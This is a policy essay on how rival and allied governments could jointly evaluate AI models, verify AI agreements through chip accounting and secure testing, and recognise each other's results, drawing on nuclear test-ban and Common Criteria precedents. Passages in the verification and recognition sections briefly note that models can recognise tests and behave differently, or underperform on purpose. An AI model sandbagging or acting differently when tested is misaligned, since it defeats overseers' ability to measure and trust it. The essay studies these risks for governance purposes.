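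The competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

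By early December the two governments had not announced a joint test or published a shared test method. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent had said he expected was still the closest they had come to joint evaluation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What rivals can safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four risks of cooperating on safety research: it might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Tests of dangerous capabilities are less suitable, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a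 pathogen may contain useful information about making one.

| What a government shares | What a rival could do with it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| General test methods | Find faults in its own systems | Low |
| Definitions of failure | Understand what the other side regards as an accident | Low |
| A format for incident reports | Recognise a warning and pass it on quickly | Low |
| Results on its own systems | Learn where those systems fail | High |
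| Attack techniques | Use them against the other side's models | High |
| Model internals | Copy the model or look for hidden weaknesses | Very high |

Both presidents say they want human control, and the two militaries could agree on a way to measure it. Each would show an operator 100 recommendations from a machine, ten of them deliberately wrong, and count how many of the ten the operator rejects in the time that combat would allow. An operator who rejects nine is supervising the machine, but one who rejects only two is mostly approving whatever it proposes. Each military could run the test at home and keep the result secret.

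Neither rival would then know how the other had done. But each has its own reasons to run the test honestly, since an army that deceives itself about its operators will lose battles and may bomb the wrong target. Sharing methods between rivals works best when the recipient wants accurate results for its own use.

Better test methods will help an enemy build better weapons, which is a good reason not to share methods for improving accuracy against particular equipment. But methods for finding errors such as mistaking a passenger aircraft for a bomber are worth sharing, because an enemy system that makes such errors is dangerous to both sides.

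The two governments could also rehearse the incident channel. Each would send the other a fictional report at an unannounced time and record how long it took to reach someone with the authority to act. The report could give the time of the incident, the kind of target, whether the attack was spreading and how to recognise it. Deciding whether to include the software flaw that the AI used would be harder. The receiving country would need to know about the flaw to fix it, but the sender's own spies might be using it.

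#### Starting with open models

Rivals can jointly test models whose weights are public. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their most capable models, and some American companies publish theirs. The American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing China's permission. China took no part in that work, so it had little reason to accept the institute's criticisms.

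In a joint exercise, an American and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same 200 tasks on one open model from each country. If the Americans reported that a model succeeded in 60 per cent of the tasks and the Chinese reported 40 per cent, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 5 points. The testers could read each other's records to see whether the settings, the translation or the grading caused it. They would learn whether their measurements agreed without revealing anything that companies had not already published.

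Neither government would learn much from this about the other's most dangerous models, which may well be closed. It would give both governments a method they trusted, in case they later agreed to use it on something more sensitive.

### Evaluation and verification

An evaluation measures what a system does. Verification checks whether a country is keeping an agreement, and it is harder because the country may be trying to hide something.

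Suppose the United States and China agreed not to release any model that takes over a company's network in more than 5 per cent of attempts. China presents a model that succeeds in 2 per cent. This result reassures the Americans only if Chinese users receive the same model and China has no undeclared powerful models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats confirming test results as only one part of verification. Inspectors would also need to confirm that developers had trained the declared models as they claimed, account for the use of known data centres, and check for hidden ones.

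In a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect this evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts more weight on physical inspection, which could often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

| Option | What it could show | Readiness, as the two papers judged it |
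|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Almost any violation that employees know about | Largely ready, but success depends on how loyal staff are and how well they lie |
| National intelligence | The same, plus hidden sites | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | How many chips are there and whether they leave | Possible immediately if governments allow access |
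| Limits on data links between chips | That separate groups of chips cannot easily train one large model | Needs minor changes to existing technology, and physical monitoring |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips ran | Some exist, but they may not withstand a determined state |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Needs research, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
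| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and a computing site that both sides trust |

Small gaps in the accounting of chip use can matter. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 97 per cent of them and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the remaining 3 per cent would allow about 9 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a tenth of a hypothetical training cap of 10²⁵ operations, but eleven such centres could exceed the cap unnoticed if they shared the work. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

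Both papers also discuss ways to test a secret model without seeing it. The two governments would agree on the test software. The model's owner would then load the model into a protected part of a chip, which would run the test and release only the agreed result. To check that the model in use is the one tested, inspectors could compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights, which would differ if even one weight had changed.

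This would work well if both sides trusted the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a state. Chinese and American officials could also suspect hidden flaws in chips from each other's country. The fingerprint would not reveal whether a developer had trained the model to do badly in tests. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that even if engineers solve the security problems, tests may remain too weak to establish many important properties of AI systems.

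### What the nuclear experiments can teach

Rivals have measured dangerous technology together before. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to work out how countries could exchange seismic records to detect underground nuclear tests. Governments told the experts not to judge whether the system could adequately verify a test ban, which left that political question to diplomats.

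In a two-month trial in 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when seismic waves arrived and how large they were. In 1991 the experts exchanged full recordings, which data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed. A third trial began in 1995 and contributed to the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature the next year. The experts could practise every day on earthquakes, which no government needed to hide. AI testers could practise on open models in much the same way.

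Scientists acting unofficially did more than draft texts. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet authorities reportedly made the Americans switch the instruments off during nuclear tests. The scientists could still study how the local rock carried seismic waves, which turned out to be important.

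#### The joint experiment of 1988

A treaty that the two superpowers had signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, largely on seismic evidence. But the rock at Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion there looks bigger from a distance. Seismologists have fitted formulas to each site, where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

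- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A seismic magnitude of 6.0 corresponds to an explosion of about 370 kilotons in Nevada but only about 117 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for a Soviet test could mistake a legal explosion for a gross violation.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans placed a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing showed the yield. The Reagan administration put the uncertainty of this method at about 30 per cent, compared with a factor of two for seismic estimates. For an explosion measured at 150 kilotons, the range was therefore roughly 115 to 195 kilotons instead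 of 75 to 300.

A cable so close to a bomb might also pick up electrical signals that reveal the bomb's design. The verification protocol the two governments signed in 1990 allowed for devices that block such signals. It also had the visitors bring two identical sets of equipment, so the host could choose one for the measurement and keep the other to examine. The 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

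#### Checking a warhead without seeing it

From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists studied how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state, the British played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's material. They also developed an "information barrier", a radiation detector that examines a sealed container and shows only a green or red light. The full reading, which could reveal secrets, stays inside the device. The protected chip that Scher and Thiergart describe would do something similar for an AI model.

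The host has to be sure that such a device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not rigged it. Random selection helps the inspectors. Suppose the host supplies ten detectors, one of them rigged. The inspectors take apart five at random and use one of the others for the measurement. They have a 50 per cent chance of finding the rigged detector and only a 10 per cent chance of using it on the warhead.

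Britain and Norway are allies, however, and they used no real warhead in their exercises. The exercises showed that the procedure could be carried out, but not how well it would work between countries that distrust each other.

#### Where the comparison fails

An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, whether or not the government responsible wants it to. A satellite might detect a large data centre or its heat, but not what a model has learned there. AI inspectors would therefore depend more on the host's consent than seismologists did.

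The two superpowers also had an agreed unit for the yield of a bomb, the kiloton, but there is no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is. A model that fails a hacking test in March may pass it in June with better software around it, even if its weights are the same. Unlike bombs, some models can also recognise a test and behave differently.

Deleting an AI model is harder to verify than dismantling a warhead because models can be copied. A developer that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have another copy on a drive elsewhere. Private companies also own most of the models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons.

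The nuclear scientists also had more time. The Geneva experts worked for 20 years on physics that hardly changed. The 1988 experiment served a treaty that already set a limit of 150 kilotons, while the United States and China have no agreed limit on AI for their testers to measure. They could still repeat the most useful part of that experiment by testing the same open model and comparing their results. If American testers were using settings that exaggerated what Chinese models could do, as the Nevada formula exaggerated Soviet explosions, both governments could find out before either made an accusation.

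## How a test result from one country comes to be accepted in another

An American and a Chinese laboratory could test the same open model and get the same answer without having agreed to rely on each other's next test. Governments that want to stop repeating each other's tests need mutual recognition, an agreement by which one country accepts another's test results or certificates. With mutual recognition, ten countries that would each have evaluated the same 30 new AI models a year could run 30 evaluations between them instead of 300.

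Some of the other 270 would still have been useful. Suppose a single evaluation misses a dangerous ability one time in five. Three evaluations with independent errors would all miss it less than one time in a hundred. Countries that share one test lose this protection, so they need better reasons to trust it than if they planned to check its result themselves.

### From one laboratory to many countries

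In older industries, governments have usually built up this trust in stages.

| Step | What it requires | What a foreign government gains |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | Instructions that a stranger could follow | Knowledge of what the testers meant to do |
| Accredited laboratories | An outside body inspects staff, equipment and records | Evidence that the laboratory can carry out the method |
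| Checks between laboratories | Two laboratories test the same thing, or one reviews the other's work | Evidence that competent testers get the same answer |
| Mutual recognition | Governments promise to accept the outcome | Freedom from repeating the test |
| New members | Proof of competence from those who want to issue results, and much less from those who only use them | More results to draw on |

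Accreditation bodies in more than 100 economies already recognise one another's inspections of testing laboratories, using the standard ISO/IEC 17025. But accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water must show separately that it can measure arsenic. An AI institute could apply for accreditation, but inspectors would want evidence that its methods measure what it claims, and that evidence would be hard to produce.

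Laboratories can check each other by measuring the same sample. Organisers of these comparisons often calculate a score, E = (x − r) / √(U² + V²), where x is the laboratory's result, r is a reference result, and U and V are their 95 per cent margins of error. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. An open-weight AI model would make a good sample, since everyone can download identical weights. If a reference institute found that a model completed 60 per cent of a set of tasks, give or take 6 points, and a new laboratory found 45 per cent, give or take 8, the new laboratory would score −15/10, or −1.5. It would need to find the cause of the difference before anyone relied on its other results.

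### Common Criteria

The closest precedent for AI is the security certification of computer products, which also deals with software, hidden weaknesses and human attackers. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a company states what its firewall or smart card protects against, a licensed laboratory examines the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work. The standard has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product rather than how secure it is. At EAL2 the laboratory has fairly limited information about the design. At EAL4 it also examines some of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply mathematical proofs about the design.

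In 2000, governments began the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), a worldwide scheme for accepting these certificates. It had 36 member countries in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Eighteen national schemes were issuing certificates in March 2023, and the other members only accepted them.

Members originally accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. In 2012 they agreed in outline to lower this limit. Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, a consultancy's account of the negotiations, describes 17 drafts and a text that all 26 members at the time had to approve. The new arrangement took effect in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, the German cyber security agency. Members now accept certificates for most products only up to EAL2, but can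 accept them up to EAL4 for a product that meets a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements for one kind of product that governments, companies and laboratories write together. In practice, recognition went no higher than EAL2 in 2019, according to *Transitioning Existing Certification Schemes to the Emerging EU Certification Framework* (2019), a study by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

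The CCRA's *Vision Statement* says that members wanted comparable and reproducible results without making products much more expensive or much slower to reach the market. They concluded that recognition should be based on the "achievable common level" of the shared profiles. ENISA notes that many of the criteria require expert judgement, so a common method does not guarantee consistent results. Higher assurance levels probably leave more room for such differences, and a government that accepts a foreign EAL4 certificate also relies on the foreign evaluator's judgement.

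The CCRA committee recorded that two members objected to the EAL2 limit. The company atsec (2012), which runs test laboratories, also objected. It pointed out that if a product had no shared profile, governments that wanted a more thorough evaluation could no longer share the cost with other members. A product might also fit no profile simply because it was new. AI developers would constantly face this problem, since a committee could easily spend longer writing a profile for a kind of agent than companies spend selling it.

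The CCRA gained ten members between 2013 and 2025, while its members promised to accept less. This fits the theory of breadth and depth, but that reduction may not be what attracted the new members. All nine countries that joined from June 2017 to August 2025 joined as consumers, which accept certificates and need no laboratory of their own. Of these, only Poland had begun issuing certificates by the end of 2025. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those from other countries. Its cyber security agency had decided that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few companies wanted it.

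### Higher levels in Europe

Most European members of the CCRA also had a more demanding agreement among themselves, called SOG-IS after the committee of officials behind it. SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) lists agencies from eight countries, and by 2019 the agreement had 17 members. They accepted certificates up to EAL4 for any kind of product, and up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar chips and for devices in tamper-resistant boxes, such as payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours.

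The members checked one another's work. A laboratory could be private, but it normally needed accreditation and a licence from its country's certification body, which had to monitor every evaluation in progress. Each country could have only one recognised certification body, and it had to belong to the government. Before a new body could issue recognised certificates, it went through a shadow certification, in which experts from other members followed its work on a real product. Every existing member then had to vote in favour, and an abstention blocked approval. At least two of the most qualified members were to reassess the body about every five years. To certify hardware at the higher levels, a body also had to prove special skills, including the use of shared attack methods.

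Members of the group of 17 accepted EAL7 for a smart card but only EAL4 for an operating system. The group's smaller size, compared with the group of 36, can't explain that difference. Members accepted higher levels where they had agreed on how to attack a narrow class of product and had checked who could do it. TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* describes how the Dutch, French, German and Spanish authorities went further still, informally accepting one another's security checks on companies' sites for more than a decade.

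Even these governments kept the right to refuse certificates. A member could reject a certificate for a product that would protect classified information, and if talks failed to settle a dispute, it could stop recognising the disputed certificates. In *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, Kallberg (2012) counted the militarisation of cyberspace among the obstacles to making the Common Criteria a global standard. A defence ministry would probably want the same right to refuse an ally's certificate for a frontier model.

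EU law is now replacing the agreement. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, national schemes in the EU had to stop issuing new certificates at the start of March 2026, which left a single European scheme, the EUCC. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) provides for certification bodies to assess one another and sets conditions for recognition agreements with countries outside the EU. The regulation's two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on how thoroughly the laboratory searched for weaknesses.

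Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to testing. In May 2021 an agreement between the EU and Switzerland stopped covering medical devices, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026). Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the same requirements as those in any other non-EU country, although their devices had not changed.

### Chemical safety data

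The OECD's system for chemicals shows that a broad group can accept much more than the CCRA does. Under a 1981 decision, each OECD member must accept another member's safety data on a chemical if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines cover the test itself, for example how many rats receive each dose and which organs the testers examine. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory plans, records and stores a study, so that an inspector can reconstruct it years later. American regulators had introduced such rules in the 1970s, after discovering that a large testing company, Industrial Bio-Test, had faked data.

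National authorities inspect the laboratories, and experts from other countries periodically assess those authorities. Since 1997 countries outside the OECD have been able to join on similar terms, and Brazil, India and South Africa have done so. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals saves governments and companies about €309 million a year, largely by avoiding repeated tests. The figure deserves some caution because the OECD was assessing its own work, but the saving is easy to believe, since a long-term animal study can cost millions and a company may sell the same chemical in dozens of countries.

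Members accept each other's test data but draw their own conclusions from it. Suppose a study finds no harm in rats that receive 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight each day. One regulator divides that dose by 100 for safety and permits people 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. Another divides by 300 because it is concerned about children, and permits about 0.03. Neither has to repeat the study to set its own limit.

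| Arrangement | Members | What they accept | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRA | 36 in August 2025 | Certificates | EAL2, or EAL4 with a shared profile |
| SOG-IS | 17 in 2019 | Certificates | EAL4, or up to EAL7 for two kinds of hardware |
| OECD chemicals system | 38 OECD members and several others | Full test data | Each country draws its own conclusion |

Chemical regulators under the OECD system need to trust only the laboratory work, whereas Common Criteria members accept a verdict and so have to trust the judgement of whoever reached it. I think this difference explains the OECD's success at least as well as its standard methods do, and it suggests that AI institutes should try to exchange detailed records before certificates.

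### What has to stay the same

Chemists have a big advantage over AI testers because benzene is the same substance in Japan as in the United States, and it will still be the same next year. A test result on an AI model is useful in another country only if five things match, or if the testers report them well enough for that country to allow for the differences.

| Condition | How it changes | What testers should report |
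|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer updates the model under the same name | A dated version, or a digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Safeguards | The developer tightens or relaxes its filters | Which safeguards were on |
| Tools | The model gains a web browser or new agent software | Every tool and permission |
| Effort | Testers allow more attempts or write better prompts | Attempts, token limits and time spent on prompts |
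| Scoring | A different person or judge model grades the answers | The scoring rule and a sample of graded records |

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that what a model can do depends more and more on how people run it after training. A model may do better if it reasons for longer, makes repeated attempts or works through agent software. A government could therefore accept an accurate foreign result and still misjudge the product sold at home, if that product runs the model differently from the test.

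Differences in testing effort can be enough to change a verdict. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following April the research institute Epoch AI, which had built the set, tested the released version of o3 and reported about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better software around the model. The two had also tested different selections of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. If a government had required extra safeguards for any model that solved 20 per cent, the two testers would have disagreed about whether o3 needed them, even though neither had made a mistake.

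The American and British institutes likewise ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet differently at hacking in 2024, after using different puzzles.

Testers can deal with part of this problem by publishing every attempt instead of one score. Suppose an institute runs a task n times and the model succeeds c times. The chance that k attempts picked at random from those runs include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model succeeds in two of ten runs, that chance is 20 per cent for one attempt and 78 per cent for five. A government worried about amateurs who would soon give up could use the first figure, and one worried about a foreign intelligence service that would keep trying could use the second. Neither government could work out from ten runs what would happen in a thousand.

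Some findings are also easier for another country to accept than others. If an institute shows that a model can break into a simulated network, another government can confirm this from the record. If the institute reports that the model failed, the other government has to ask how hard the testers tried and whether the model performed below its ability. Similarly, one successful attempt to bypass a model's safeguards proves that they can fail, while a hundred failed attempts prove little about whether the next will work. Governments could therefore agree to accept each other's evidence that a model is dangerous long before they accept evidence that it is safe.

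Updates complicate certification even for ordinary software. Viou (2026), a French security expert, criticises the Common Criteria for freezing the certified version of a product, which means a company that fixes a flaw no longer sells exactly what the laboratory examined. The EUCC addresses this by letting companies certify their process for issuing patches. CCRA certificates normally stay on the list of certified products for five years, which would be far too long for a frontier model. An AI agreement would need a much shorter limit and a list of changes that require a new test, such as further training or access to a new tool.

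Chemists can also publish their methods in full, because publication doesn't change how a rat reacts to a chemical. AI testers have to keep some of their questions secret so that models can't be trained on them, and a receiving government may therefore have to accept results on questions it has never seen. It could send an inspector to read the questions at the institute that holds them, much as foreign experts follow a shadow certification.

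### Steps towards recognition

No government appears to have made a general commitment to accept another's test of a frontier model in place of its own. Canada may well act on British findings that reach it through Five Eyes channels, but nothing published obliges it to. The Network's best-practice document sets out shared methods, and its joint tests worked rather like comparisons between laboratories. But its members have not announced a system for accrediting evaluators or promised to use one another's results.

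International standards bodies have done more to standardize how companies manage AI than how frontier models are tested. Under ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an auditor can certify that a company has policies, clear responsibilities and a process for handling AI risks. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), covers the auditors' competence. Such a certificate can be valid in many countries, but a company that holds one could still release a model that helps people write malware.

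The EU AI Act encourages the European Commission to seek recognition agreements with other countries covering the bodies that assess products such as high-risk AI systems. The Act instead requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate those models themselves, so there is no certificate for another country to recognise.

Ansari suggests that governments could together establish shared certification authorities that no country could create alone. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed one in detail in 2023, an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. Its inspectors would check whether each country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards, and members would restrict trade in AI with countries that failed. Inspecting ten regulators is much less work than testing hundreds of models, and civil aviation authorities already accept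 international audits of their safety oversight. But someone would have to write the minimum standards, and governments have not agreed even on the shared risk thresholds they promised in Seoul. The trade restrictions would also have the least effect on the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries.

A few institutes could start with a much smaller agreement to accept one another's records of dangerous abilities for a named version of a model, provided each institute had recently passed a comparison on an open model. Countries without an institute could join as users, as Bangladesh and Cyprus joined the CCRA in 2025. They would still need a few people who could read the records and judge, for example, whether a result from five attempts without internet access applies to the agent a local bank is about to buy.

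## Whether broad frameworks and small groups should be paired

If a few institutes agreed to accept one another's records of dangerous abilities, they would have created one more small group. Governments could run it separately from the UN dialogue and the summit declarations, or they could connect the two levels. The case for connecting them rests on five premises:

1. Universal forums cannot agree on the details of testing. In Seoul, about 60 states promised only to keep discussing test protocols for military AI.
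2. States with dense common interests can agree on those details, as the AUKUS partners did when they exchanged models and Australia attacked its partners' robotic vehicles.
3. Detailed evaluation needs secrets and trust, since a leak can spoil a test and a thief can misuse a stolen model.
4. The results can serve outsiders, who can act on a warning without having run the test.
5. Small groups do not drain or split the broad framework.

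The first four claims have reasonable support, though each has exceptions. The OECD's chemical tests show that dozens of states can agree on fine detail when the subject changes slowly, and the 2026 dispute over British access shows that even very close allies may withhold what a tester needs. The claim that small groups do not harm broad ones has much less support.

### What the premises leave out

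The conclusion would not quite follow even if all five premises were true. Most of them are reasons to form small groups, and none is about what the broad framework contributes. A sceptic could accept all five and still advise governments to stop going to summits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* comes close to this position. It warns that those who expect global AI governance to come from summits or broad frameworks may wait a long time.

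The argument therefore also needs the premise that the broad framework does something useful that the small group cannot. It can bring in rivals whom no group of allies would admit, and it can give outsiders a regular place to receive findings and question them. Neither benefit is automatic. Members of a small group could easily keep their findings to themselves, and officials from other countries might not know what to do with a report they did receive.

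The argument also has a stronger premise than it needs, because a small group could do some harm to the broad framework and still be worth having. Suppose 60 states each get a benefit of 1 from a broad framework. Three of them form a testing group worth an extra 10 to each, but it distracts them so much that the broad framework becomes half as useful to everyone. The three members gain 30 from their group, and the 60 states together lose 30. The total is unchanged, but each of the 57 outsiders is worse off by 0.5. Pairing benefits the outsiders only if the group's findings are worth more than 0.5 to each of them.

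### Do small agreements undermine broad ones?

A small group could weaken a broad framework by using up officials' time, by giving its members less reason to bargain with everybody else, or by provoking outsiders into forming a rival group.

AI governance forums already put considerable pressure on officials' time. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide. Writing for the Lowy Institute, Abhinandan Kumar describes a "coalition fatigue" in which governments attend more meetings and issue more statements without achieving proportionately more. If a ministry sends two officials to each of ten forums, and each forum takes each official three weeks a year, the total is 60 weeks of staff time, more than one person's full year. A large ministry could easily absorb this, but a small one might have to drop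 a forum, and would probably choose the one that produced the least.

#### The evidence from trade

Trade economists have studied the effect on bargaining for more than thirty years. Members of the World Trade Organization must normally charge one another the same tariff on the same product, but may charge less to partners in a regional trade agreement. In 1991 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether such agreements were building blocks or stumbling blocks to freer trade worldwide.

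In *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (2006), Nuno Limão found that in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that ended in 1994, the United States cut tariffs less on goods it imported from preferred partners than on similar goods from elsewhere. He argues that the United States had granted preferences partly in return for help on other matters, such as drug trafficking, and that lower tariffs for everyone would have made those preferences less valuable. He and Baybars Karacaovali later found a similar pattern in the European Union.

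Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas reached the opposite result in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?* (2008). They studied ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001 and found that when a country cut its tariff for a regional partner in an industry, it tended to cut that industry's tariff for everyone else afterwards. A likely reason is that these countries had fairly high tariffs. If a country lets in a neighbour's expensive steel duty-free but taxes cheaper steel from elsewhere, it pays too much for steel, and cutting the general tariff reduces the loss.

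This effect appeared where each country could set its own external tariff, but not in customs unions, where members share one and have to agree before changing it.

The overall history is harder to interpret. Governments began a new round of world trade talks in Doha in 2001 and never completed it as planned. Over the next two decades, the number of regional trade agreements in force rose from fewer than 100 to more than 350. Regional deals may have drawn effort away from the world talks, but governments may equally have turned to them because those talks had stalled.

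Some small groups have clearly helped outsiders. In 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and other information technology if enough others joined to cover about 90 per cent of world trade in those products. They applied the cuts to imports from every WTO member, including countries that had promised nothing in return. The founders could do this because the agreement would cover so much of the trade that free riders did not matter much. More than 80 governments now take part.

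#### What carries over to AI

Members of a testing group would probably share methods with outsiders more readily than findings. Early access to a model or early warning of a software flaw, unlike a published method, is worth more when fewer governments have it. The United States could use such access or warnings to reward allies, much as it used tariff preferences, and would then have a reason not to offer them to everyone.

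The difference between customs unions and looser agreements also suggests that testing groups should let each member release its own findings without the others' consent. Requiring unanimous consent would let the most secretive member block any release, even if a more open member were ready to publish. Members would still need one another's permission to release shared secrets, but they could agree in advance which material counts as secret.

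The record for AI itself is mixed. The Network grew out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the Paris Call later gave it a role in making results comparable, so the two levels seem to have helped each other. The United States let its work on the Political Declaration lapse while it continued to test military AI with its AUKUS partners. The Trump administration's hostility to international rules explains that lapse better than the idea that the AUKUS work drew effort away from the Declaration. Nobody has shown that a small testing group has damaged a broad AI framework, but the evidence goes back only a few years.

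### Other ways to organise the work

Several writers would leave institutions separate and improve the connections between them. The Carnegie Endowment argues that a division of labour suits AI because governments must do several things at once, from explaining the science to limiting military uses. Separate institutions can also start work before anyone has negotiated a treaty. The paper cites cyberspace as a cautionary example, where quarrels among the major powers left governance extremely fragmented.

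Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, agree that several institutions are better than one, but find the existing set weak. By March 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that had adopted UNESCO's Recommendation had worked with the agency on its policy tools. Roberts and colleagues would put most of the effort into existing bodies, which could share information and take guidance from a common group of experts, perhaps at the OECD with a mandate from the G20. They point to climate policy, where governments relied more on decentralised action after the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009. But global emissions kept rising, so the example shows only that cooperation can survive a failed summit.

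A single central body would have more political power and avoid duplicated work. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weigh these advantages against the risk that it would be slow and brittle. They also expect strict rules to deter states from joining. If the founders designed the body badly, everyone might be stuck with it.

A central body could also grow out of a small group. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that develops from the Network, begins monitoring national regulation, and later tries out inspections of data centres. Countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. That would be a powerful incentive for most countries but not for the United States, and it would weaken for China as its own chips improved. Belfield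 acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if frontier models stopped needing enormous computing power.

#### One treaty, with details to follow

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose one for AI, with a possible protocol on safety and model evaluation. Usually only parties to the main treaty may join a protocol, but they don't all have to. A few states could therefore agree on detailed testing rules in a protocol to a treaty that everyone had joined, pairing a small group with a broad framework.

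But protocols can take a long time. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol followed its parent treaty on the ozone layer by only four months. Villalobos and Maas would therefore write firm duties into the AI treaty wherever states already agree, and list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. This would help reduce delay, but a state that did not want a protocol could still attend every meeting without agreeing to anything.

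Camelli and de Mooij propose a faster UN roadmap, with six annexes that governments would complete in 24 months. One annex would contain a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and another would include templates for mutual recognition. They argue that only the UN can bring together the countries that build AI and those that are only affected by it, and that rules written by small groups would reflect the power of a few. But the General Assembly designed the Global Dialogue for discussion, not negotiation, and gave it no new money from the regular budget. Governments would have to change the forum's purpose before they could use it to negotiate the annexes.

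#### Starting with coalitions

In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, Ariga (2026) focuses on middle powers that supply what the United States needs. The Netherlands makes advanced chip-making equipment, and Japan and South Korea have important parts of the chip industry. All three could work through Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI and chip supplies. Ariga suggests that its members agree on requirements for testing, red-teaming and incident reports, and buy only AI systems that meet them.

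This gives the suppliers something to bargain with, but they depend on the United States too. Ariga notes that allies who fly the F-35 rely on American software to keep it ready for combat. She also writes that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to remove safeguards that the Pentagon objected to, and that American forces used its Claude model in strikes on Iran despite an official ban on the company's products. Ariga takes the episode as evidence of how much the Pentagon depends on private suppliers, but it also shows that a supplier's refusal may not stop its customer.

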